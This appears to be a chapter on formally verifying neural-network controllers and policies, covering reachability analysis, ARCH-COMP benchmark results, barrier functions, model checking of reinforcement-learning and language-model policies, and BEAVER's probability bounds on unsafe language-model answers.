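The proofs about ACAS Xu and image classifiers covered one network evaluation at a time. To prove that a car will stop in time, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop by combining bounds on the network with the equations for the vehicle's motion.

The usual method, reachability analysis, extends the airlock search from single states to whole sets of states:

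1. Start with a set that contains every allowed starting state, such as "50 to 60 metres from the obstacle, at 10 to 12 metres per second".
2. Bound the controller's outputs over this set, with the same techniques that verifiers use for image classifiers.
3. Push the set and the outputs through the equations of motion. This gives a new set that contains every state the system could be in after one control step.
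4. Check that the new set does not touch the unsafe region, then go back to step 2.

Each set is an over-approximation, so if none touches the unsafe region, no real run enters it during the time analysed. A car can also hit something between control steps, so many tools compute sets that cover those intervals too.

### How errors build up

Take a system with a single number x and a controller that corrects half of the error at each step:

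x(t+1) = x(t) + u, with u = −0.5x(t).

If x starts between −1 and 1, then u = −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that treats x and u as unrelated adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state, x + u. But the sum can't reach 1.5, because u is −0.5 when x is 1. If the verifier substitutes u = −0.5x, it finds that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), which lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

This is the same mistake as with x − x, but here each step starts from the exaggerated result of the step before:

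| Step | Range if x and u are unrelated | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.5 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | ±2.25 | ±0.25 |
| 5 | ±7.6 | ±0.03 |
| 10 | ±57.7 | ±0.001 |

The controller works well, but the first verifier would conclude that it might be wildly unstable.

The shape a verifier uses to store a set can also cause errors. Suppose it stores every set as an upright box and the system turns by 45 degrees at each step. An upright box around a tilted square is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the verifier's box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

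### Sets that keep the link

Verifiers reduce these errors by describing sets in ways that preserve the connections between quantities.

A zonotope describes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x = e and u = −0.5e, so x + u = 0.5e, and the range is exact. Where a step is not linear, the verifier adds a new symbol for the error. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is within 0.25 of 0.5z + 0.25, so the verifier can write ReLU(e) as 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e₂. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of symbols, so they can describe curved sets.

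A star set adds linear constraints on the symbols, so a verifier can handle a ReLU exactly by splitting the set into one star for each case, as Reluplex does. But the number of stars can double at every undecided unit.

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus a range for the remaining error. For example, when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, x − x³/6 is within 0.0003 of sin(x). Taylor models suit vehicles that turn, because the equations for their motion contain sines and cosines.

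### Five seconds of adaptive cruise control

Since 2019, researchers have compared tools for this problem in a category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition. One benchmark, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe along with the others, is a car that follows another car at a safe distance. Its state consists of the position, speed v and acceleration a of both cars. Speed is the rate of change of position, acceleration is the rate of change of speed, and acceleration itself changes at the rate

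−2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where c is the commanded acceleration and the last term represents air drag. The car therefore follows a command with a delay of about half a second.

The controller is a network with five layers of 20 units. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the car's speed, the distance to the car in front, the difference in speed, the chosen cruising speed and the desired time gap, and it returns c. At the start the cars are 79 to 100 metres apart. The following car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the one in front at 32 to 32.2. The car in front then brakes with a command of −2. The specification is that for the next five seconds the distance stays at or above

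10 + 1.4v metres,

where v is the speed of the following car. At 30 metres per second this is 52 metres.

All four tools in the 2026 competition proved it in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. Each proof covers 50 decisions in a row from infinitely many starting states, much more than the ACAS Xu proofs did.

The specification is not very demanding, though. Under the benchmark's equations, a controller that always commanded zero acceleration would be about 68 metres behind the car in front after five seconds. A controller would have to give a steady command of about +1 to break the rule in that time. So the proof shows that the network does not speed up much towards a braking car, but not that it brakes. The proof also covers only those five seconds, and the car in front is still moving at about 23 metres per second when they end.

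### The 2026 competition

The competition had 12 benchmarks, some with more than one controller. A dash in the table means that a tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Cart on a spring, 3 controllers | 4 | 3 proved | 3 proved | 2 proved | 3 proved |
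| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | Proved | Proved | – | Proved |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus last advisory | 3 proved, 5 violated | 3 proved, 5 violated | – | 2 proved, 2 violated |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Proved | Proved | Violated | Proved |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | No answer | Proved | – | Proved |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | Violated | Violated | – | Violated |
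| Airplane | 12 | Violated | Violated | – | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | Proved | Proved | Unclear | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved | Proved | – | No answer |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No answer | – | – | No answer |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | Proved | Proved | – | No answer |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Proved for fewer starts | No answer | – | – |

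Between them, the tools settled ten of the 12 benchmarks, counting VerticalCAS, which they analysed in simplified form. For the balanced pole, CORA needed the starting range cut to 40% of its original width in each of the four variables, leaving about 2.6% of the original set. This controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency makes the errors build up.

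No tool solved the docking problem. The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target through a formula with square roots, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear specification. The starting set probably contributes too, since a spacecraft that starts as close and as fast as allowed is only 0.007 metres per second below the limit. JuliaReach did find a proof when the range of starting speeds was half as wide.

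Unlike the other tools, which hold each command constant until the next control step, immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously. On the single pendulum, the choice of assumption determines whether the same network satisfies the specification. For attitude control, the competition report gives a violation in its table but a proof in its text.

VerticalCAS belongs to the same family of systems as ACAS Xu but advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The specification requires the altitudes to differ by more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within the advisory. To simplify this choice, the tools modelled the pilot as always taking either the middle acceleration or the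 one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the two slowest descents safe under the first assumption and only the slowest under the second. The second assumption still doesn't cover every possible pilot response, because an acceleration that keeps the aircraft farther apart at one second may lead to a worse advisory at the next.

No network could have prevented some of the violations. At 28.5 feet per second, even the strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark, applied immediately, leaves the aircraft less than 98 feet above the intruder after two seconds. The specification also leaves out horizontal distance. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting during the period it covers, so a violation is not a near collision.

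These networks are small, with at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools and the same number of benchmarks the year before, and the four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems. Training can make more difference than the choice of tool. CORA took 412 seconds on the standard navigation controller but two seconds on one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

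Better verifiers may still extend the range. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine the network and the equations of motion in one large graph, so that their tool can still express a late state in terms of the starting state. On the 2025 benchmarks, with motion modelled in fixed time steps, the tool proved six of the eight specifications that hold, but failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. The proofs do not cover the moments between steps.

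### Guarantees without a time limit

A proof can cover all future time if the verifier finds an invariant set, which is a set of states the system cannot leave once it is inside. In the example with x and u, every state between −1 and 1 moves to a state between −0.5 and 0.5, so one step of analysis proves that x stays between −1 and 1 forever.

A barrier function is a way to describe such a set. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain that its main advantage is to replace a condition on whole runs with a condition on single states. Take a car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and maximum braking b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so let

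h = d − v²/(2b).

The car can still stop in time exactly when h is at least 0. Under full braking, d and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. If h starts at or above 0 and the controller brakes fully whenever h reaches 0, the car never hits the wall. To prove this for a neural controller, a verifier has to check the network's output at every state where h = 0, but it does not have to follow any run.

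Engineers usually want a controller to start reacting before the last possible moment, so they require the rate of change of h to be at least −αh, for some positive number α. This lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches 0.

A Lyapunov function is a similar tool for proving that a system settles at a target. It is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. In the example, x² works because it shrinks to a quarter of its value at each step.

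Such a function is hard to find because there is no general recipe. If the equations are polynomials, a computer can look for a polynomial barrier function and prove the condition by rewriting an expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. This scales poorly as variables are added. Another option is to train a neural network as the barrier function. Training tests the condition only at sampled states, so a verifier then has to prove it for the whole region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this with the same kind of straight-line bounds that α,β-CROWN uses, and handles significantly larger networks than earlier tools based on logic solvers.

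Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from a different question: from which states could any controller at all keep the system safe? It assigns each state a value V, the smallest margin from the unsafe region that the system will ever have if it always takes the best action. In discrete time,

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

where l(x) is the margin now and f(x, u) is the next state after action u. A computer stores V on a grid and updates it until the values stop changing. The states where V is at least 0 form the largest possible safe set. For the car and the wall, these are the states where d is at least the stopping distance. The method can also treat wind or another disturbance as an opponent who always makes the worst choice.

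The number of grid values grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the two-variable example of the car and the wall needs 10,000 values. Wang and colleagues use a model racing car with five variables, which would need ten billion, and the 12-variable quadrotor would need 10^24.

An engineer can use V as a safety filter. The neural controller drives until V falls to 0, and then the filter replaces its command with the best safe action. The safety guarantee depends on V and the vehicle model and holds whatever the network does, so the engineer doesn't have to verify the network.

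Researchers train a network to approximate V so that they can get past the limit on variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on problems with up to 80 dimensions, but an accurate approximation is not a proof. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network to be cautious, so that the set it marks as dangerous contains the true one. This makes the errors less harmful, but the training does not prove that the network marks every dangerous state.

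### Which images should a proof cover?

All of these methods assume that the controller receives a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed. If it receives a camera image instead, the verifier needs a description of the images possible in each state, and nobody can describe that set precisely. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that a picture of a car five metres ahead also depends on the weather, the car's appearance and everything else on the road.

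One solution is to replace the camera with a second network that generates images. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. The controller receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and steers accordingly. The researchers trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as which part of the dashed centre line is visible. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs instead of 128.

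They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across the runway's width, if it starts out pointing roughly along the runway. For starting headings within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the set of cells it can reach shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and then stops changing, so the guarantee holds indefinitely.

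The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. All the training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. The generator produced flawed pictures near the limits of its two extra inputs, so the researchers narrowed the range of those inputs. To estimate what the generator misses, they calculated how far each training picture was from the nearest picture the generator could produce. Most training pictures were close to a generated one but not identical, and a proof about the generated picture does not automatically hold for the training picture.

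Cai and colleagues then tried a harder case, a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. When they analysed one control step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, not even the one for a car almost 60 metres away and barely moving. Such a car covers at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, which lasts a twentieth of a second. But the verifier rounds each result outwards to whole cells, which are 60 centimetres long, so the car seems able to move one cell closer at every step until it reaches the obstacle.

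Analysing three steps together avoids some of this rounding. Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe this way and found crashes from 3,463, which left 3,868 undecided. When they had the controller act five times a second instead of 20, only 3.5% of the cells remained undecided, but the controller crashed from slightly more cells.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all 10,000 cells with the same generator. They also worked backwards from the crash to compute which states could lead to it, which settled more cells than any other type of proof they used. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes from the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours on a graphics chip. Most of these crashes are unavoidable. Full braking in this model slows the car by about 7.9 metres per second every second, so by the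 stopping-distance formula, no controller could stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting states.

For colour images they trained a new generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. Because these inputs have a clear meaning, unlike those of the earlier generators, the proof covers a set of conditions that can be described. So far they have settled just over 80% of the cells. They trained and tested the generator on simulated images, and acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that it matches the camera it replaces.

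Other researchers have tried to remove the extra inputs. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image per state. This makes the analysis tighter, but the proof no longer covers changes in lighting or weather. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses geometry instead of a learned generator to calculate how the image changes as an object moves or turns, so the scene must be simple enough to describe geometrically.

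The type of vision network also affects how long verification takes. In about ten hours of computing on the colour benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network, 55 with a similarly sized network that uses attention, the mechanism behind language models, and only ten with a larger attention network. The larger network was the most accurate of the three, with less than half the error in its distance estimates.

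## Learned policies in worlds small enough to enumerate

Some learned policies act in worlds small enough for a verifier to check every state. If an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 16 squares, the verifier can run the policy on each square and record its choice. The verifier doesn't need to compute bounds on the network's output, so the network can have any size or design. A vehicle controller can meet infinitely many positions and speeds, so its verifier has to reason about whole sets of states instead.

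A trained policy also shrinks the search. When SPIN searched a planner's domain model, it had to follow every action the model allowed. A fixed policy picks one action in each state, so the verifier only has to follow that action.

### From a decision process to a chain

The usual description of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, a list of actions for each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state.

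An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy π makes that choice, only chance remains, and the result is a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability on each step. The verifier builds this induced chain piece by piece:

1. Start with the starting state.
2. Take a state that has not yet had its turn and ask the policy for an action.
3. Look up in the MDP where that action can lead, and with what probabilities. Add any new states to the list.
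4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state is left.
5. Pass the chain to a probabilistic model checker, such as Storm, together with the specification.

Engineers write the specification in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which adds probabilities to the kind of temporal logic that Clarke and Emerson used. "The chance of ever running out of fuel is below 1%" becomes

P<0.01 [F empty],

where F stands for "eventually". PCTL can also limit the number of steps, as in "the chance of a blackout within 1,000 steps".

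### A lake with four holes

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that applies this procedure to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. One of its test worlds is Frozen Lake, a standard training exercise with 16 squares, numbered 0 to 15 row by row. The agent starts on square 0 and has to reach a frisbee on square 15 without falling into the holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. Because the ice is slippery, the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other with equal probability. If a move would take it off the edge of the lake, it stays where it is.

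After 100,000 training episodes, the network's chance of falling into the water was 0.18. It fell only from square 6, which has a hole on either side. The moves below reproduce this figure, as well as the size of the chain that Gross and colleagues report:

| Square | Move | Where the agent may end up | Chance of eventually falling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Down | 8, 10 or 13 | 3/17 |
| 10 | Left | 6, 9 or 14 | 4/17 |
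| 6 | Left | 2, 10 or the water at 5 | 8/17 |
| 13 | Right | 9, 13 or 14 | 2/17 |
| 14 | Down | 13, 14 or the frisbee | 1/17 |

The agent is in no immediate danger on squares 0 to 4 and square 8, and it always reaches square 9 from them, so its chance of ending in the water from any of these squares is also 3/17. Every other entry is the average of the chances at the three places where the agent may land next, with the water counting as 1 and the frisbee as 0. For square 9, the average is (3/17 + 4/17 + 2/17) / 3 = 3/17, or about 0.18. Storm solves equations like these for all the states together. The answer covers every run, including those in which the agent slides about for thousands of steps.

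### How much a fixed policy saves

| World | States: MDP → chain | Transitions: MDP → chain | Result for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 → 14 | 152 → 34 | Falls in with probability 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 → 252 | 39,608 → 507 | Never runs out of fuel |
| Stock market | 14,760 → 130 | 89,506 → 377 | Never goes bankrupt |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1.08 million → 1 million | 119 million → 29 million | 471 steps on average before a collision |
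| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1.89 million → 1.77 million | 212 million → 52 million | 546 steps on average |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3.15 million → 2.99 million | 360 million → 89 million | Failed |

The taxi's policy visits only 3% of the states in its world, but in collision avoidance, where an agent has to keep away from two obstacles, fixing the policy removes hardly any states. The chain for the 10 × 10 grid has 10^6 states, one for every combination of positions of the three objects, but only a quarter of the full MDP's transitions. Having fewer transitions let Gross and colleagues check the chain on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, whereas Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP. Building the chain took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than four.

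COOL-MC can also handle imprecise sensors. Suppose a taxi's sensor can't distinguish between fuel levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the tool then allows every action that the policy would choose at any of them. This leaves some choices open, so the result is again an MDP, and Storm calculates the best and worst cases.

### Language models as policies

Since COOL-MC only asks the policy for an action, the policy can just as well be a language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, define it as

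π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

Here I turns the state s into a prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from the answer. If O finds no valid action, it returns a default action or an error. In the taxi world, the prompt contains the location of the petrol station, the taxi's coordinates and remaining fuel, and a request for the name of one action.

They tried five open models small enough to run on their own machine. The table gives the probability of the bad event, with the number of states in the chain in brackets:

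| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the lake | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

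On the lake, an agent that moves at random falls in about 98.6% of the time, so four of the models did barely better than chance. Mistral got a perfect score by staying safe without doing the task, like the airlock whose doors never open again. Its chain has only four states, and the only four squares where an agent can stay for ever without risk are those of the top row. Mistral must therefore have chosen "up" every time, sliding along the edge and never reaching the frisbee.

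These models were weak even in 2025, and Gross and colleagues did not try to optimise the prompts. A leading model of late 2026 would probably do far better, and the procedure would be the same. The main drawback is the time the model takes to answer. DeepSeek's model, which reasons before it answers, took over four hours on the lake, or about 15 minutes per state. The Llama model processed roughly one state per second in the stock market. At Llama's speed, the 11 × 11 collision grid would take 20 days, although an engineer could run many queries in parallel.

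The results also depend on the model being memoryless and deterministic. It receives only the current state, with none of its earlier moves, and the researchers fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same answer. A commercial chatbot usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities, which makes it a different policy.

Random choice is not an obstacle in principle. If the policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

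Σₐ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the method to stochastic policies. Applying it to a language model requires the probabilities of the possible answers, which the software Gross and colleagues used did not provide. Some of the savings would also disappear, because a language model that samples its words normally gives even a foolish action a small probability, so the chain could contain nearly every state in the MDP.

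If the model is deterministic, the search lists the model's choice in every state the model can reach. An operator could deploy this list instead of the model, and the proof would then no longer depend on random seeds or on how a particular chip rounds. This works only if the world is small enough for such a list to exist.

### Grouping states with a solver

Listing states one at a time stops working at a few million on an ordinary computer. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) proposes grouping states by yes-or-no facts called predicates. The method, policy predicate abstraction, then uses a solver to check whether the network can ever choose an action that leads from one group to another.

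Suppose a state consists of two whole numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 5, and is unsafe if x < y. The predicate x ≥ y divides the 36 states into a safe group and an unsafe one. One action lowers x by 1, and the agent can take it only if x ≥ y. From x = y = 1, this action leads to x = 0, y = 1, which is unsafe. An analysis that ignores the policy therefore has to allow a step from the safe group to the unsafe one.

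Policy predicate abstraction adds the network's equations to the solver's query. The action is dangerous only in the five states where x equals y, from (1, 1) to (5, 5). If the solver shows that the network selects another action in all five, and no other action leads to the unsafe group, every run that starts in a safe state stays safe. The abstraction is an over-approximation because it includes a step between two groups if even one state in the first group allows it.

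The solver, Marabou, works with real numbers, so it may return x = y = 2.5, which is not a state. The verifier then splits the problem into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 and runs the solver again. Each query contains only one copy of the network. Bounded model checking needs a copy for every step of the run, and in these experiments it rarely got beyond seven steps.

At first the researchers had to supply the predicates by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this with counterexample-guided refinement. The program starts with no predicates. When it replays an unsafe path on real states, the replay can fail because at some state the network chooses a different action from the one the path requires. The program then finds another state in the same group where the network does choose the required action, and adds predicates that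 separate the two states. Because the number of states is finite, this always ends in a proof or a real counterexample, given enough time.

They tested 27 policies, each a network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes:

| Task | Policies | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stacking 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
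| Stacking 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle with 8 tiles | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Truck crossing a weak bridge | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the block tasks, the specification limits how many blocks may lie on the table at once. Moves can fail, and the proofs cover every pattern of failures, every starting arrangement that meets a stated condition, and runs of any length. The proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours. The general model checker nuXmv found the same six counterexamples, none longer than four steps, but proved no policy safe.

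These networks are smaller than those of ACAS Xu, but the proofs cover whole runs instead of single decisions. The worlds are larger than they sound, because in the block and tile tasks the state includes a count of each piece's failed moves. In the 2022 experiments, a program that listed the states one by one ran out of memory on every task except a small racetrack. On the racetrack it took less than a second, while policy predicate abstraction proved nothing until it had so many predicates that each state was in its own group.

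### Trees and probabilities

Many practical policies choose only among the actions possible in the current state. This complicates the problem given to the solver, but Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, reduced the computation needed to nearly that for policies without the restriction.

Changing the type of policy can help more than improving the verifier. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained sets of decision trees to imitate neural policies. The trees did about as well as the networks, and verifying them was typically orders of magnitude faster. The new test cases included a logistics problem from Airbus and a small robot that must not drive into a wall.

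All of these proofs assume that a move can fail at any time, however unlikely that is. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) accounts for how likely each failure is. Its program calculates lower and upper bounds on the chance of reaching an unsafe state from the worst starting arrangement. For one policy that stacks four blocks, the program took about two hours to place this chance between 17% and 19%.

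It finished on 16 of 32 policies. In ten of those, the chance of an unsafe state was at least 95%, so the program mostly proved that policies were bad. In ten of the unfinished cases, it could only narrow the chance to between 10% and 100%. The general probabilistic model checkers solved only one of the 32 cases between them, although they had to work from a translation of the network into their own languages, whereas COOL-MC runs the network directly.

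### Policies with memory

A language-model agent usually chooses its next action based on a record of what it has done so far. The verifier can still treat such an agent as memoryless by including that record in the state. On the lake, an agent that remembers only its previous square has at most 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of current and previous square to check.

If the agent remembers everything, the states never repeat. The lake has only 16 squares, but each move on the ice has up to three outcomes, so after 20 moves there can be up to 3^20 different histories, or about 3.5 billion. Construction of the chain stops only when there are no new states to add, which may never happen if the record keeps growing. The verifier can then check only runs up to a fixed length.

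A memory of fixed size makes the search finite but does not make it practical. A notepad with room for 100 letters and spaces has about 10^143 possible contents. A deterministic agent would write only some of them, but nobody can tell in advance how many.

Checking some specifications also requires memory. For "never cross the bridge before visiting the depot", the verifier must track whether the depot has been visited, so it runs an automaton alongside the chain, as SPIN does. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the combination can be exponentially larger than the original system.

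### When the state is free text

In the experiments with language models, every state had exactly one prompt. If a customer types the request, the same state can have many prompts. A ten-word sentence with three reasonable choices for each word has 59,049 versions. The model may respond differently to any of them, so the verifier would have to query them all.

Grouping would be the natural remedy, but policy predicate abstraction can't yet provide it. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the method needs access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task. The solver also has to reason about the whole network, and the largest network in these proofs had 128 hidden units. The predicates are linear conditions on numbers, such as x ≥ y, and nobody knows how to express "the customer wants a refund" in that form.

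### When nobody knows the rules

The lake's probabilities are correct by definition, because the lake exists only as an MDP. For an agent that browses the web or handles a company's email, nobody has a list of the possible next states, let alone their probabilities. Marzari and colleagues treat multi-step verification as applying to worlds whose rules are known or can be safely over-approximated.

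One option is to build the MDP from recorded runs. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* that the guarantee is then limited by how complete the records are. Suppose an action appears 1,000 times in the records and never causes harm. By the 3/n bound, it could still cause harm up to 0.3% of the time. An agent that takes it 100 times could then have a 26% chance of causing harm at least once, but the chain built from the records would put that chance at zero. Even exact model checking of that chain would therefore give a statistical certificate at best.

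The alternative is to assume that the surroundings can do anything not ruled out. This is sound, but it can make every policy look unsafe. Vinzent and colleagues had to leave slippery roads out of their racetrack because, if every attempt to steer or brake may fail, some run ends in the wall whatever the policy does.

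## All the answers a language model could give to one prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

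The formula that produces these probabilities never returns exactly zero, so unless the software filters out unlikely tokens, the model could write any text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^165 possible answers of 32 tokens. Some are abusive, and some contain somebody's private address. The claim that a model never reveals a private address is therefore false for practically every unfiltered language model. But most of these answers are so unlikely that nobody will ever see them, so it is more useful to ask how probable the bad answers are in total.

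### A tree of possible answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt satisfies a specification. The specification is an oracle, a program that checks a finished answer and always gives the same result for the same answer.

BEAVER stores the possible answers in a tree. Each branch adds one token, and each node holds the text up to that point and its probability. A leaf, the end of a branch, is unresolved if its text is unfinished or the oracle has not yet judged it. The search goes as follows:

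1. Take the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
2. If its text is unfinished, run the model on it once and add a new leaf for every possible next token. Such a run, called a forward pass, is the main cost.
3. If its text is finished, have the oracle judge it.
4. Repeat until no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

The lower bound is the total probability of the answers the oracle has accepted. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the answers it has rejected.

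Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot for another customer's email address, and the specification is that the answer contains no such address. To keep the tree small, we treat each phrase as one token. The model answers "I can't share that" with probability 0.6, begins "The address is" with probability 0.3, and begins another way with probability 0.1. The oracle accepts the refusal, so the lower bound is 0.6. The upper bound is still 1.0 because BEAVER has not found a violation.

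BEAVER then expands "The address is", the most likely unresolved leaf. The full answer "The address is confidential" has probability 0.1, and the answer with the real address has probability 0.2. After the oracle checks both answers, the lower bound is 0.7 and the upper bound is 0.8. The remaining gap of 0.1 is the probability of the openings BEAVER has not explored.

These bounds are sound at every step, so an engineer can stop the search at any time and keep the result. Expanding a leaf divides its probability among its continuations, so the leaves' probabilities always add up to 1. The lower bound counts everything unresolved as a violation and the upper bound counts it as acceptable, so the true value lies between them. The method is a form of branch and bound, as in α,β-CROWN, but it splits a probability instead of a range of inputs.

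Expanding the most likely leaf first also takes the fewest forward passes. A text can't be more probable than its beginning, so to reach a tolerance of 0.001, any verifier that works this way must expand every unfinished text with a probability above 0.001. BEAVER expands only those. There are fewer than 1,000 of them at each length, since their probabilities add up to at most 1. Answers of up to 32 tokens therefore need fewer than 32,000 forward passes, however large the vocabulary is.

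BEAVER drops very unlikely tokens to save memory, but it counts their probability in the upper bound so that the bound stays sound. It can also stop exploring a branch once a violation occurs that no later words could undo. In an example with shell commands, Wadhwa and colleagues show that rejecting two forbidden commands as soon as they appear avoids three of eight forward passes and lowers the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83.

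### Certified risky, certified safe or left open

Wadhwa and colleagues tried BEAVER on five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

- *Privacy.* The model has to complete an email address. An answer violates the specification if it contains one of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of the energy company Enron. Answers have at most 16 tokens.
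- *Secure code.* The model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. A pattern-matching tool looks for insecure code in the continuation, which has at most 32 tokens.
- *Toxicity.* The model finishes a sentence chosen to provoke abuse, again in at most 32 tokens. An answer violates the specification if a classifier gives it, or any beginning of it, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

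Each task had 300 prompts, all with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. BEAVER certified a prompt as risky if it proved that the probability of a violating answer was more than 10%, and as safe if it proved that the probability was at most 10%. A "safe" prompt could therefore still produce a violation up to one time in ten. The table shows how many prompts were risky, safe and open, in that order.

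| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
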